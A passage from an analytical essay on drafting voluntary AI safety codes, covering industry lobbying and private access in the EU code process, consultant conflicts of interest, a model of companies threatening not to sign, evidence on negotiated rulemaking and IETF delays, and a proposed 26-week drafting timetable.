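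The IETF could partly satisfy both sides. It approved a description of the disputed method for publication without recommending the method, and people who distrust it can often choose the hybrid. But people exposed to a dangerous model didn't choose the threshold in a safety commitment and can't opt out of it. Chairs should therefore use rough consensus for objections about whether a test works, what it costs and what a clause means. They should send objections about how much risk is acceptable to a randomly selected panel or an elected body.

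## Private access, conflicts of interest and the threat not to sign

Drafters can properly address every public objection and still produce a text that favours certain companies, because companies can also influence a code outside the public process. They can meet the drafters in private, have business ties with the staff who support the drafters and, if the code is voluntary, threaten not to sign it.

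### Meetings before the public sees a draft

US agencies must take comments on a proposed rule, but they don't have to record who helped shape it beforehand. The Environmental Protection Agency kept extensive but incomplete records of this for a series of rules limiting toxic air pollution, each covering one industry, such as boat building or coke ovens. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) uses those records to study 90 of the rules.

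Before publishing a proposed rule, the agency had an average of 178 contacts with outside groups. Industry made 84 informal contacts per rule, such as meetings, calls and letters, and exchanged another 86 written communications after formal requests for information. State regulators made nine contacts per rule, and public interest groups made 0.7.

Industry made 120 private, informal contacts with the agency for each one made by public interest groups. The ratio fell to about 20 to one when the agency asked for public comments. Industry sent 81% of those comments and public interest groups sent 4%, according to the abstract of *Rulemaking in the Shade*.

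Wagner and colleagues chose this agency partly because observers regard it as resistant to cruder kinds of capture, such as gifts and cosy relationships. Its staff seem to have met industry mainly because they needed information. One official feared writing ridiculous rules because "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". Firms also have a good reason to approach an agency early. If the agency changes a rule's basic design after proposing it, it may have to issue a second proposal and take comments again, so it will tend to refuse such requests.

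The study measured influence only from the proposal onwards, so it doesn't show how much the early contacts achieved. Between the proposal and the final rule, changes favoured industry by four to one, but the coders assumed that every weakening came from industry.

Companies got another chance to influence the rules once they were final, and the agency later revised about 70% of them. In an older case about wood preserving, 267 individuals and groups commented but only three groups went to court, and the litigation weakened positions that environmental groups had won earlier. The EU code's taskforce, which only signatories can join, could have a similar effect.

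Regulators drafting the Volcker Rule, which stops American banks from speculating with their own money, also heard from different groups in letters and in meetings. In *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, Krawiec analysed the agencies' meeting logs and about 8,000 letters they received before proposing a text. Most of the letters came from the public, and more than 7,000 were form letters or variations on them, according to Better Markets' *Duke Law School's Kim Krawiec and the Sausage Making of Financial Reform*. The financial industry had 347 meetings with the agencies, or 93.3% of the total, as Roll Call's *Rules of the Game* (2011) reported. Public interest and advocacy groups had 18, about as many as JP Morgan Chase alone.

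A review of the study on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, notes that Krawiec was careful not to make dramatic claims about what the meetings achieved. That caution looks wise, because when the final rule came out in 2013, The Nation's *The Volcker Rule* judged that it would improve banking if regulators enforced it properly, and that the outnumbered reformers had made a real difference. Meeting counts are good evidence of unequal access, but they don't show how much each side influenced the rule.

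### The EU's provider workshops

The charge that the EU's drafters gave technology companies privileged access comes mainly from *Coded for Privileged Access*, which the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory wrote with a German counterpart, LobbyControl, in April 2025. The two groups relied on lobby papers and interviews with insiders, several of them anonymous.

By their account, about 15 US companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made up nearly half of those invited to the workshops for model providers. Some 350 other organisations could not attend. In the larger meetings, they submitted questions through an online platform and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Sources said the organisers sometimes avoided controversial questions. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants so that she could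 find allies, but didn't get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards.

Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop but got one only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom-of-expression group, said the organisers told the groups at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible. An early workshop could have affected the code's basic structure.

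Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that participants were promised minutes of the provider workshops but never received them, while the Commission has said that it shared high-level minutes. Both could be right if the minutes came late or reached only some people. Either way, high-level minutes would not have let an outsider rebut a particular technical claim.

Google had the opposite complaint. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, it said that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. That is correct as a count of participants, but it leaves out the workshops. (It also doesn't help Google's case that it made the complaint in a private meeting.)

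The Commission rejected the campaigners' charge. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second statement is hard to reconcile with workshops that the AI Office held only for providers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain was more charitable, describing the arrangement as a possible compromise because the AI Office had included civil society without being required to.

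In the last months, ordinary participants had no draft to comment on. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, a commentary critical of the companies, makes the more serious allegation that a few leading US providers had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version during that time. If so, those providers could object to exact wording that nobody else had seen.

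### What changed between the drafts

Corporate Europe Observatory compared the second and third drafts and found that the third had weaker duties on the points where companies had lobbied. The final text fits this pattern less clearly.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that providers must assess | Moved to a list of other risks for potential consideration | Not one of the four risks that providers must always assess, but they must consider risks to fundamental rights |
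| Copyright in datasets from third parties | "Copyright due diligence" | Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information | No separate measure |
| Output that infringes copyright | Prohibition on infringing uses | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk | Technical safeguards to prevent it, and a ban on infringing uses in the provider's terms |

In papers sent to member states, Google and Microsoft had both asked, in identical wording, for discrimination to become an optional risk. The third draft made it one. This is the campaigners' best evidence. It proves that the two companies coordinated or copied from a common source, but not that their papers caused the change, because nobody has shown publicly that the papers reached the chairs.

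The chairs may also have had a legal reason, since the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can discriminate too. But a group of members of the European Parliament wrote in March 2025 that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" a law that legislators had agreed on, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

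The copyright rules became looser in one respect and stricter in another. The final code has five copyright measures, according to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, and the earlier duty to check other people's datasets is not among them. But its rule on infringing output is stricter than the third draft's. The stricter rule is evidence against the idea that companies simply dictated the text, though providers may have cared less about output because filtering it is probably cheaper than tracing the origin of training data.

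To tell whether lobbying caused a change, a researcher would need to know who else asked for it and what reasons the chairs gave. The case for capture would be strong if only Google and Microsoft had asked to take discrimination off the mandatory list and the chairs recorded no reason, but much weaker if academics and small firms had also wanted it removed.

### Who did the staff work

To support the drafting, the AI Office hired a consortium made up of two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the contractors prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written submissions. This work can determine which objections the drafters notice.

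All three organisations had ties to companies that the code would cover. Wavestone was helping to deploy Microsoft's Copilot in French companies and won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while it was working for the AI Office. Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS's corporate members included Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Corporate members pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year and get "input on CEPS research priorities".

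These financial ties differ in size. CEPS receives at most €150,000 a year from five memberships, whereas Accenture earns substantial revenue from selling generative AI services. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest but could be politically problematic. The campaigners gave no example of a summary that misrepresented a submission, but outsiders could not have found one without seeing both the submissions and the summaries.

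In June 2025, the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. They pointed out that the Commission's own tender barred contractors with conflicting interests that might affect their work (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). No decision on the complaint appears to be public. *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* (The Brussels Times, spring 2026) mentions three open inquiries about AI, none of them about the consultants.

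Earlier cases suggest that the complaint could have gone either way.

- In 2020, the Ombudsman found that the Commission should have been "more vigilant" before hiring the asset manager BlackRock for a study on banking supervision, according to Agence Europe's *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case*, but did not find maladministration.
- In a case that the European Ombudsman (2023) closed without a ruling, the Commission had cancelled a consultancy's contract for a study of merger policy because people might see the result as biased.
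- Tobacco manufacturers complained about an anti-smoking network that held a contract on tobacco control. In European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission handled concerns regarding alleged conflicts*, the Ombudsman was satisfied with the Commission's checks.

Even if the campaigners' complaint had succeeded, the decision would have come too late. The merger case took more than six months from complaint to decision, and the final AI code came out five weeks after the campaigners filed their complaint.

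### A model of the threat not to sign

A stricter voluntary code reduces risk more at each company that signs, but fewer companies sign it. A company can exploit this by threatening not to sign.

Suppose ten providers each create 10 units of risk, or 100 in total, and each percentage point by which a provider cuts its own risk costs it €1 million a year. Signing brings goodwill and lighter supervision, worth €10 million a year to the first provider, €20 million to the second, and so on up to €100 million for the tenth. Each provider signs if the benefit at least covers the cost.

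A code that requires a 50% cut in risk costs each signatory €50 million. The fifth to tenth providers sign, and each removes 5 units of risk, for a total of 30. If the law makes every provider that doesn't sign cut its risk by 30%, staying out costs €30 million, so signing costs only €20 million more. Nine providers then sign and remove 45 units, and the one that refuses must remove 3, for a total of 48.

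| Cut required by the code | Signatories without a legal duty | Risk removed | Signatories with a 30% legal duty | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 | 18 | 10 | 20 |
| 50% | 6 | 30 | 9 | 48 |
| 80% | 3 | 24 | 6 | 60 |

Without the legal duty, moving from 50% to 80% loses more through departing signatories than it gains through strictness, but with the duty the stricter code is better. In the top row, if signing counts as compliance, a 20% code attracts all ten providers because it is easier to meet than the law, and it removes 20 units when the law alone would have removed 30. A full list of signatures can therefore mean that the code is weaker than the law.

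Drafters don't know what signing is worth to each company, so a company can bluff. Suppose there is no legal duty and the draft requires a 60% cut, which five providers would sign, removing 30 units. The tenth provider is one of the five and would gladly sign, but it announces that it will refuse anything above 40%. Drafters who believe this expect to remove 24 units if they stand firm and 28 if they give in, because seven providers would sign at 40%, so giving in looks sensible. With the legal duty and an 80% code, the same threat should fail, because the code would still remove 55 units without the tenth provider but only 40 if weakened to 40%.

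The model leaves out a lot. Some signatories will break their promises, and providers create very different amounts of risk. A threat from one responsible for half of it would be much harder to resist. But the basic result doesn't depend on the model's numbers. A legal duty for companies that refuse to sign makes their refusal less harmful to everyone else.

### Threats in practice

While the EU code was being drafted, Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. Google later signed and Meta did not. Nobody outside Google can tell whether it was bluffing or whether changes to the third draft persuaded it to sign. A civil society participant thought the drafters wanted to give the companies "enough to get them to sign", because a code without them would be a joke.

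The EU had a fallback, since Meta must obey the AI Act even though it didn't sign. But enforcement was more than a year away when the chairs finished the text, so the fallback was a distant threat during the negotiations. The US government was also pressing the Commission to back down, and companies may reasonably have doubted that the Commission would be strict with those that refused to sign.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France launched in November 2026, is not legally binding. Six countries and ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The text promises outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common risk limits. Drafters can evidently weaken a text a great deal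 and still not get the signatures they most need.

Civil society groups can also withhold their support, but they have less leverage. In 2014, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, brought companies and advocates together to write a voluntary privacy code for facial recognition. Nine consumer and privacy groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, walked out in June 2015, after 16 months, because the industry side would not agree even that companies should get people's permission before using the technology to identify strangers in the street. The remaining participants published recommendations a year later without that requirement.

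The walkout damaged the code's credibility but couldn't stop it, because the code consisted of promises by companies. The companies also risked little if the talks failed, because no federal law required consent for collecting scans of people's faces, although Illinois had required it since 2008. Reporters Without Borders also left the EU process, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, while other groups stayed because they feared the code would be weaker without them. One representative who stayed worried about rubber-stamping the process.

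### Remedies

Published meeting logs are the usual answer to private access, but the American experience with them is a little discouraging. After the 2010 financial reform law, agencies began to list their meetings with outsiders. Sunlight Foundation's *Who met most with regulators to try to shape the Volcker Rule?* (2013) found that only three agencies did so reliably. The Los Angeles Times' *Financial reform law offers look at lobbyists' efforts to shape it* found that the lists attracted little notice and did not seem to affect the rules. Elisse Walter, a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, said the meetings were like those "we have always had".

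Those logs mainly helped researchers like Krawiec. Participants in a drafting process would get more from a log that gave each company's arguments, included any papers the company handed over, and was published while others could still reply. It should cover meetings with ministries, because Google and Microsoft took their case to member states. Otherwise lobbying may move to meetings that nobody logs. European standards bodies, for example, do not have to publish the minutes of their meetings with the Commission, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman questions Commission’s lack of transparency*. In late November, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to improve this, according to *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

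Access can be equal without everyone attending every meeting. When a provider says in a closed session that a 30-day test is unworkable, the chairs could publish the claim without the company's name and give everyone two weeks to challenge it. Civil society groups should also get their own session before the first draft, while the structure of the code is still open. This would take a few days of the chairs' time, though a group with one policy officer would still have less capacity than Google.

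Conflict declarations work only if somebody checks them. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission's evaluators in the tobacco case looked at the bidders' signed declarations and the CVs of their staff. CVs show where people used to work but are less likely to reveal a firm's other clients. An organiser could publish each bidder's relevant clients before awarding the contract, and bar any contractor with ties to a provider from summarising submissions. An organiser could take the same precautions with senior advisers. According to Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*, the Ombudsman has opened an inquiry into the Commission's choice of AI envoy, whom campaigners accuse of holding millions of euros in AI company shares.

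Of these remedies, only a legal duty for companies that refuse to sign does much to counter the threat itself. To be credible, the duty needs a regulator that will enforce it. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under draft EU rules from October 2026, six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year limit on fining a provider, up to a maximum of ten years. That would make it harder for a company to wait out an investigation.

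The code must also require at least as much as the law, or companies could sign it to do less than the law demands. A member of the European Parliament complained to the Ombudsman that the EU's code might require less on models' energy consumption than the AI Act does. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Commission said it could assess the code only as a whole. The Ombudsman closed the inquiry in October 2026 by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). Drafters could avoid the problem by publishing a table that sets each legal duty beside the measure meant to satisfy it. Companies will also lobby over the legal duties, so officials should log those meetings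 too.

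## Drafting under a tight deadline

Logging meetings, answering objections and letting outsiders challenge a company's claims all take time, and the drafters of the EU's code for general-purpose AI were supposed to finish in about nine months. Organisers sometimes hope that reaching agreement early will save time later because nobody will fight over the finished text, and American agencies have tried this approach.

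### Does early agreement save time?

In a negotiated rulemaking, an agency appoints a committee of regulated firms, citizen groups and its own staff to try to agree on a rule before ordinary notice and comment begins. Supporters promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits, and Congress endorsed the procedure in 1990. Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, checked both promises against all 35 rules that federal agencies had completed this way since 1983. Those rules took 835 days on average.

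The claim about speed came from a study of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that included just four negotiated rules. Coglianese added the rest.

| EPA rules | Average time |
|---|---|
| 150 substantial rules begun between 1986 and 1989 | 3.0 years |
| The four negotiated rules in the earlier study | 2.1 years |
| All 12 completed negotiated rules | 2.8 years |
| Those 12 plus three unfinished ones, counted as if they had ended in December 1996 | 3.1 years |

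Coglianese's method also made negotiation look faster than it was, because he left out the preparation before the agency announced that it would negotiate.

*Reg Neg Redux* (Schuck and Kochevar, 2014) reports that opponents challenged six of the 12 completed negotiated EPA rules in court, or 50%, compared with 35% of the agency's other rules. With so few rules, the gap could easily be chance. If the true rate were 35%, six or more challenges out of 12 would happen about one time in five. The figures don't show that negotiation causes lawsuits, but they aren't evidence that it prevents them either.

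Some of the people who sued had not taken part in the negotiations. In 1991 environmental groups and the owners of a coal-fired power plant agreed, in talks outside the formal procedure, on a rule to reduce air pollution over the Grand Canyon. A water district and four irrigation districts that bought the plant's electricity expected their bills to rise, so they sued, but they lost. Taking part didn't always prevent lawsuits either. The oil industry helped negotiate a rule on cleaner petrol, yet its main trade association and Texaco both sued within ten days of publication.

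Philip Harter, the procedure's main designer, disputed these findings. He pointed out, for instance, that Congress had rewritten the Clean Air Act after one of the negotiations, which delayed the rule. Coglianese replied that new laws delay conventional rules too. Harter's better argument was that speed and lawsuits are the wrong tests, because negotiated rules are stricter and more cost-effective. He relied on interviews in which participants in EPA negotiations were more satisfied than participants in conventional rulemakings and thought more highly of the scientific analysis. Coglianese (2001), in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, answered that Harter had no credible evidence that negotiated rules were better. Participants' satisfaction doesn't prove that a rule is good, but it matters more for a voluntary code, since companies have to want to sign it.

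Negotiation also packs the work into a short, intense period. EPA managers gave it far more time than they would normally spend on a single rule. A Clinton administration review favoured the procedure but warned Congress that deadlines shorter than two years might rule it out. If that is right, drafters with nine months or less shouldn't make the text depend on a committee's unanimous agreement.

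### Rivalry and delay in the IETF

Working groups in the Internet Engineering Task Force can let their target dates slip, so their records show how long consensus takes without a firm deadline. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) tracks 2,601 drafts that working groups received between 1993 and 2003. Those that became standards took 774 days on average. Over roughly the same period, the share of participants from companies rose from about half to more than 80%.

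To separate the effect of rivalry from ordinary delay, Simcoe compared the IETF's standards with its informational and experimental documents. Those documents go through the same review, but the IETF doesn't endorse them, so companies have little reason to fight over them. Each extra percentage point of company participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, beyond any effect on the unendorsed documents. A 30-point rise would therefore add about eight months.

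The comparison is imperfect because authors can move a contested draft to the unendorsed track. Simcoe partly corrected for this by counting formal words such as "must" in each draft's first version, as a sign of what its authors originally intended.

In Simcoe's model, delay is worthwhile while the proposals are still improving, but it lasts too long when each firm profits from having its own technology chosen and the winner can't easily compensate the losers. Something similar probably applies to safety commitments, because a developer that already runs a particular test saves money if the code requires that test. A deadline stops firms from holding out but also cuts short useful work on better proposals.

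### What gives way when time runs out

In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, because the technical standards meant to explain those duties were late. The Commission had asked European standards bodies to deliver the standards by April 2025. When they missed that date, companies faced the prospect of having to comply without the standards. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports a delay of 16 months for stand-alone systems, to 2 December 2027, and a date in August 2028 for others. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes more cosmetic than real and complained that Brussels had only given itself more time.

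Officials can also meet a deadline by consulting less. The European Commission's own rules normally call for a public consultation and an impact assessment before a major proposal, but they allow exceptions for urgency. In November 2025, the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared three sets of proposals under these exceptions.

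| Proposal | Why the Commission called it urgent | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Migrant smuggling, November 2023 | Rising migration and police needs | No written record of the decision to skip the impact assessment |
| Farm policy, March 2024 | Farmers' protests, some of them violent | The Commission consulted only the four main farming organisations and published its evidence seven months after the law had passed |
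| Companies' sustainability duties, February 2025 | Europe's competitiveness | Other Commission departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment |

The Commission had a reasonable case for rushing the farm proposal, which Parliament and the member states passed within two months without substantial changes. But it could have published what evidence it had at the start. The Ombudsman accepted that officials need some discretion, but objected that the Commission's interpretation would let its leaders call anything urgent.

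In April 2026 the Commission said that it would consider shocks or crises, the consequences of waiting, legal deadlines and the political context when judging urgency. The complainants thought the list too vague, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026), which closed the cases that June. Including legal deadlines is a particular worry for AI rules, because legislators who set a short deadline may also give officials a reason to consult less.

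### How much work one round of comments makes

The EU code had 13 chairs and vice-chairs, who received 354 submissions on their first draft. Nobody seems to have published how many hours they worked, so any estimate needs assumptions. If each submission is read twice, for 30 minutes each time, and contains eight points that take ten minutes each to answer, then reading takes 354 hours and answering takes 472. Together that is about 64 hours per drafter.

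| Assumptions | Reading | Answering | Hours per drafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight points per submission, each answered separately | 354 hours | 472 hours | 64 |
| Twenty points per submission, each answered separately | 354 hours | 1,180 hours | 118 |
| Points merged into 1,000 distinct objections, at 20 minutes each | 354 hours | 333 hours | 53 |
| Eight points per submission, plus 20,000 distinct AI-written submissions read once for five minutes | 2,021 hours | 472 hours | 192 |

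The second draft came out about three weeks after comments on the first one closed. Answering every point in that time would have taken each drafter more than 20 hours a week, on top of meetings and writing, which was too much to ask when many of them were academics with other duties. The second draft received 336 submissions, which would have taken each drafter about 60 hours to answer. But they had nearly eight weeks before the third draft appeared, so this would have taken less than eight hours a week. Lack of time is therefore a good excuse for the missing answers in December 2024, but a much weaker one in March 2025.

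The AI Office's contractors also reviewed submissions for the drafters, and help of that kind can save hundreds of hours.

In the last row of the table, nearly all the extra work is reading. The 20,000 submissions would take about 1,667 hours to read, or three weeks of full-time work for 14 people. If they contained 100 objections that nobody else had raised, answering those at 20 minutes each would take only 33 hours. An organiser who expects many submissions should therefore spend money on readers and sorting software before recruiting more drafters.

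### A 26-week timetable

A government in a hurry might well ask for a code in six months. Only one of the 35 negotiated rules Coglianese studied took less than 26 weeks, and it dealt with drawbridges over the Chicago River. The EU code took 49 weeks from the call for participants to the final text. A code drafted in about half that time should cover less, perhaps only testing before release, with five or six commitments.

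The timetable below assumes 1,000 participants, 13 drafters, five full-time staff and about 350 submissions on each draft.

| Weeks | Step | Evidence for it | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Publish the scope, the timetable, the conflict declarations and the fallback text that will apply if the talks fail | Refusing to sign does less harm when a legal duty applies anyway | Partly. The EU could impose common rules but published no fallback text |
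| 3–6 | Call for evidence, with hearings of equal length for providers, civil society, and academics and small firms | Industry had 120 times as many early informal contacts with the EPA as public interest groups | Calls for evidence are common; equal hearings are untested |
| 7–8 | Write the first draft | | Yes |
| 9–11 | Comments on the first draft; a randomly selected panel considers how much risk is acceptable | The Lausanne panel finished its work in four days | Panels, yes; fitting one into a code's deadline is untested |
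| 12–14 | Sort comments, answer them in an issue log and revise | Climate scientists answered 78,007 review comments | Yes, but over years |
| 15–16 | Comments on the second draft and the log | People can still challenge a bad answer | Untested for an AI code |
| 17–19 | Answer and revise; three developers and an independent laboratory try out the required tests | The IETF's use of running code | Untested for an AI code |
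| 20–21 | Last call on the third draft: who can't live with it, and why? | IETF last calls | Yes, but without a fixed end date for the whole process |
| 22–23 | Answer the remaining objections; outside reviewers check for unanswered ones | Appeals in the IETF took months | A two-week version is untested |
| 24 | Freeze the text | EU participants saw no version between the third draft and the final one | Untested for an AI code |
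| 25–26 | Check the legal wording, then publish the code, the full log and a review date | | Partly |

The fallback text comes first because people negotiate differently when they know what will happen if they fail to agree. *In Memory of Phil Harter* (2023) recounts that Harter recommended that the agency's negotiator make this "default option" clear. A published text is better than a vague threat because companies and their critics can judge whether they would prefer it to the draft. A regulator also has to be able to enforce the text in week 27.

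The call for evidence runs before drafting starts, while participants can still change the structure. If providers make technical claims in a closed session, everyone else can challenge anonymised versions of them when commenting on the first draft. Anyone who thinks the hearings leave out an affected group should be able to ask for a place. The US statute on negotiated rulemaking gives this right to people whom a committee doesn't represent, and it would have helped the irrigation districts in Arizona.

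The rounds of comments fit the schedule only if the staff do part of the reading. If the five staff do the first of the two readings, each needs about 35 hours per round. The drafters do the second reading and answer 1,000 distinct objections, which takes each of them 39 hours, or 13 hours a week for three weeks. The drafters should be paid, because a volunteer with a full-time job could probably manage one such round, but three in a row would be a lot.

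Recruiting the panel is the step most likely to run late. The letters would have to go out in the first week, before anyone has drafted the question, and the organisers would have about ten weeks to recruit 40 people. If they can't, they could commission an ordinary survey instead.

After the freeze, drafters could correct mistakes but not change what a company has to do. They should publish the frozen version immediately so anyone can compare it with the final text.

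### Three shocks

If 20,000 distinct AI-written submissions arrive in week 11, just before comments on the first draft close, staff should read the registered participants' submissions first, in the usual way, and let software sort the rest. They could then read a random 1,000 of the others, which takes 83 hours at five minutes each, and perhaps 2,000 more that two models sort differently, which takes 167 hours. With the ordinary reading, that is about 85 hours for each of the five staff. They would finish early in the third of the three weeks, too late for the drafters to consider new points properly. Objections that appear only among the 20,000 would get their answers with the third draft instead of the second. That is unfair to the sincere senders, though they would still get an answer before the last call.

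A flood of comments in week 21 would do more damage, because the drafters would have only two weeks left. The organiser can limit it by announcing in week 1 that the last call will accept only objections to new wording or to an answer in the log. This rule would occasionally exclude a good late argument, which the organiser should save for the review.

In the second case, a large provider announces in week 22 that it won't sign unless the drafters weaken the testing commitment. It has waited until the last call is over, perhaps because nobody can now reply. The drafters should ask for its reasons in writing and publish them. If the reasons are already in the log, the drafters leave the text as it is. If the provider brings a new fact, such as evidence that the test damages a product's security, everyone gets five working days to respond, and the drafters decide before the freeze.

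Without a credible fallback, no timetable can remove the pressure on drafters to give in to a very large provider, though a published log would at least show what they conceded and what they received for it. An organiser in that position might do better to ask the largest providers in week 3 which measures would stop them from signing, and to publish the replies. The replies wouldn't be binding, but a company that raised a new condition in week 22 would face questions about why it hadn't raised it earlier.

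The third shock, a new model, is close to certain, since developers release models every few months. The invented commitment from the IETF discussion lets a provider release a model that solves at most ten of 50 hacking tasks. If a developer releases a model in week 18 that has clearly learned the tasks from its training data, the score no longer measures ability. If the code itself lists the 50 tasks, the drafters then have to reopen a commitment that people have argued over twice.

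Drafters can avoid most of this by putting the purpose of the test in the main text and the tasks and thresholds in an annex. The main text might require tests that a model hasn't seen in training and that resemble what a skilled attacker would try. When a new model comes out, drafters then need to update only the annex. Companies will reasonably object that they can't sign a promise whose numbers may change, so the code should set how often the annex can change and give them notice. The annex also needs its own log, because a threshold often matters more than the sentence that introduces it.

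If the new model appears after the freeze, the drafters should leave the text alone and record the problem for the review. But if a model known to be dangerous would now pass one of the tests, they should remove that test and let the fallback apply to its subject, because wrongly certifying a model as safe is worse than having no specific test.

### What to cut first

Drafters who fall behind should cut steps in an order they announced beforehand. Otherwise they will probably cut the steps nobody in the room defends, which tend to be consultation and publishing evidence, as happened with the Commission's three urgent proposals.

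The large online meetings should be cut first, since few people can speak at them and everyone can make the same points in writing. The hearings in weeks 3 to 6 should be kept, because they are the only time every group can influence the structure.

After that, the drafters should narrow the scope. Dropping one commitment out of six might save about a sixth of the answers, and more if it is a contested one. But contested commitments are often the most important, and a provider could attack a measure to get it dropped for lack of time. The drafters should therefore move any commitment they drop to the fallback text or to a dated second phase.

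Merging the second and third drafts saves more time than any other cut. The last call would then be on the second draft, in weeks 15 and 16, and the timetable would shorten by five weeks. However, participants would see only one revision, and any mistake the drafters made while responding to last-call comments would go into the final text unreviewed. These drawbacks are tolerable for a short code but not worth the time saved for a long one.

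The issue log should be the last step to cut. It takes about 26 hours of each drafter's time per round, but without it nobody can tell whether the other steps had any effect. If time is very short, the drafters can give one answer to all minor wording requests and respond individually only to objections about what companies must do. The InterAcademy Council recommended a similar approach for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

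### A short interim text

If 26 weeks is still too long, or some commitments remain unsettled at the freeze, the drafters can publish an interim text with a revision date. It would contain only duties that few people dispute, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents.

The IETF has long done something similar. Its working groups can publish a preliminary or controversial idea as an experimental document without endorsing it. Simcoe describes proposed changes to how computers respond to network congestion. The IETF published them so that engineers could experiment, and the proposers later submitted the underlying ideas as a standard. Unendorsed documents took 595 days on average, about six months less than standards. A year of using an interim safety code would likewise show which tests are too expensive or too easy to pass, and the next drafters could argue from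 those results.

The interim text may become permanent. Companies build their procedures around it, officials move on, and the people who wanted more have to start a new campaign. American agencies that issued rules on contraceptive cover before taking comments changed almost nothing afterwards. The Commission's remark that signatories of the EU code might develop performance indicators in future carries a milder form of this risk, because the Commission set no date.

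An interim code written in a hurry can be given an expiry date. IETF drafts lapse after six months unless revised, which does little harm because a lapsed draft binds nobody. With an AI code, the expiry rule affects who gains from delay. If the interim code lapses, a company that dislikes it only has to stall the revision. If it stays in force until someone replaces it, a company that is comfortable with it has the same incentive to stall. If a stricter text took over on the expiry date, companies would lose by stalling, but their critics would be tempted to stall instead. The best default is probably one that both sides dislike somewhat, though such a default is hard to write. No study appears to have compared these defaults for AI codes.

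Drafters can still settle the practical arrangements for a review. Holding it after 12 months would leave about six months to gain experience with the interim text and another 26 weeks to redraft it. The organiser should set aside money for the review when it publishes the interim text, and invite everyone who took part the first time. The review would start with the unresolved objections in the log and the reports from the test trials.

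A review can weaken a code, so reviewers should have to record a reason for each duty they relax, just as the original drafters did for each duty they declined to add.
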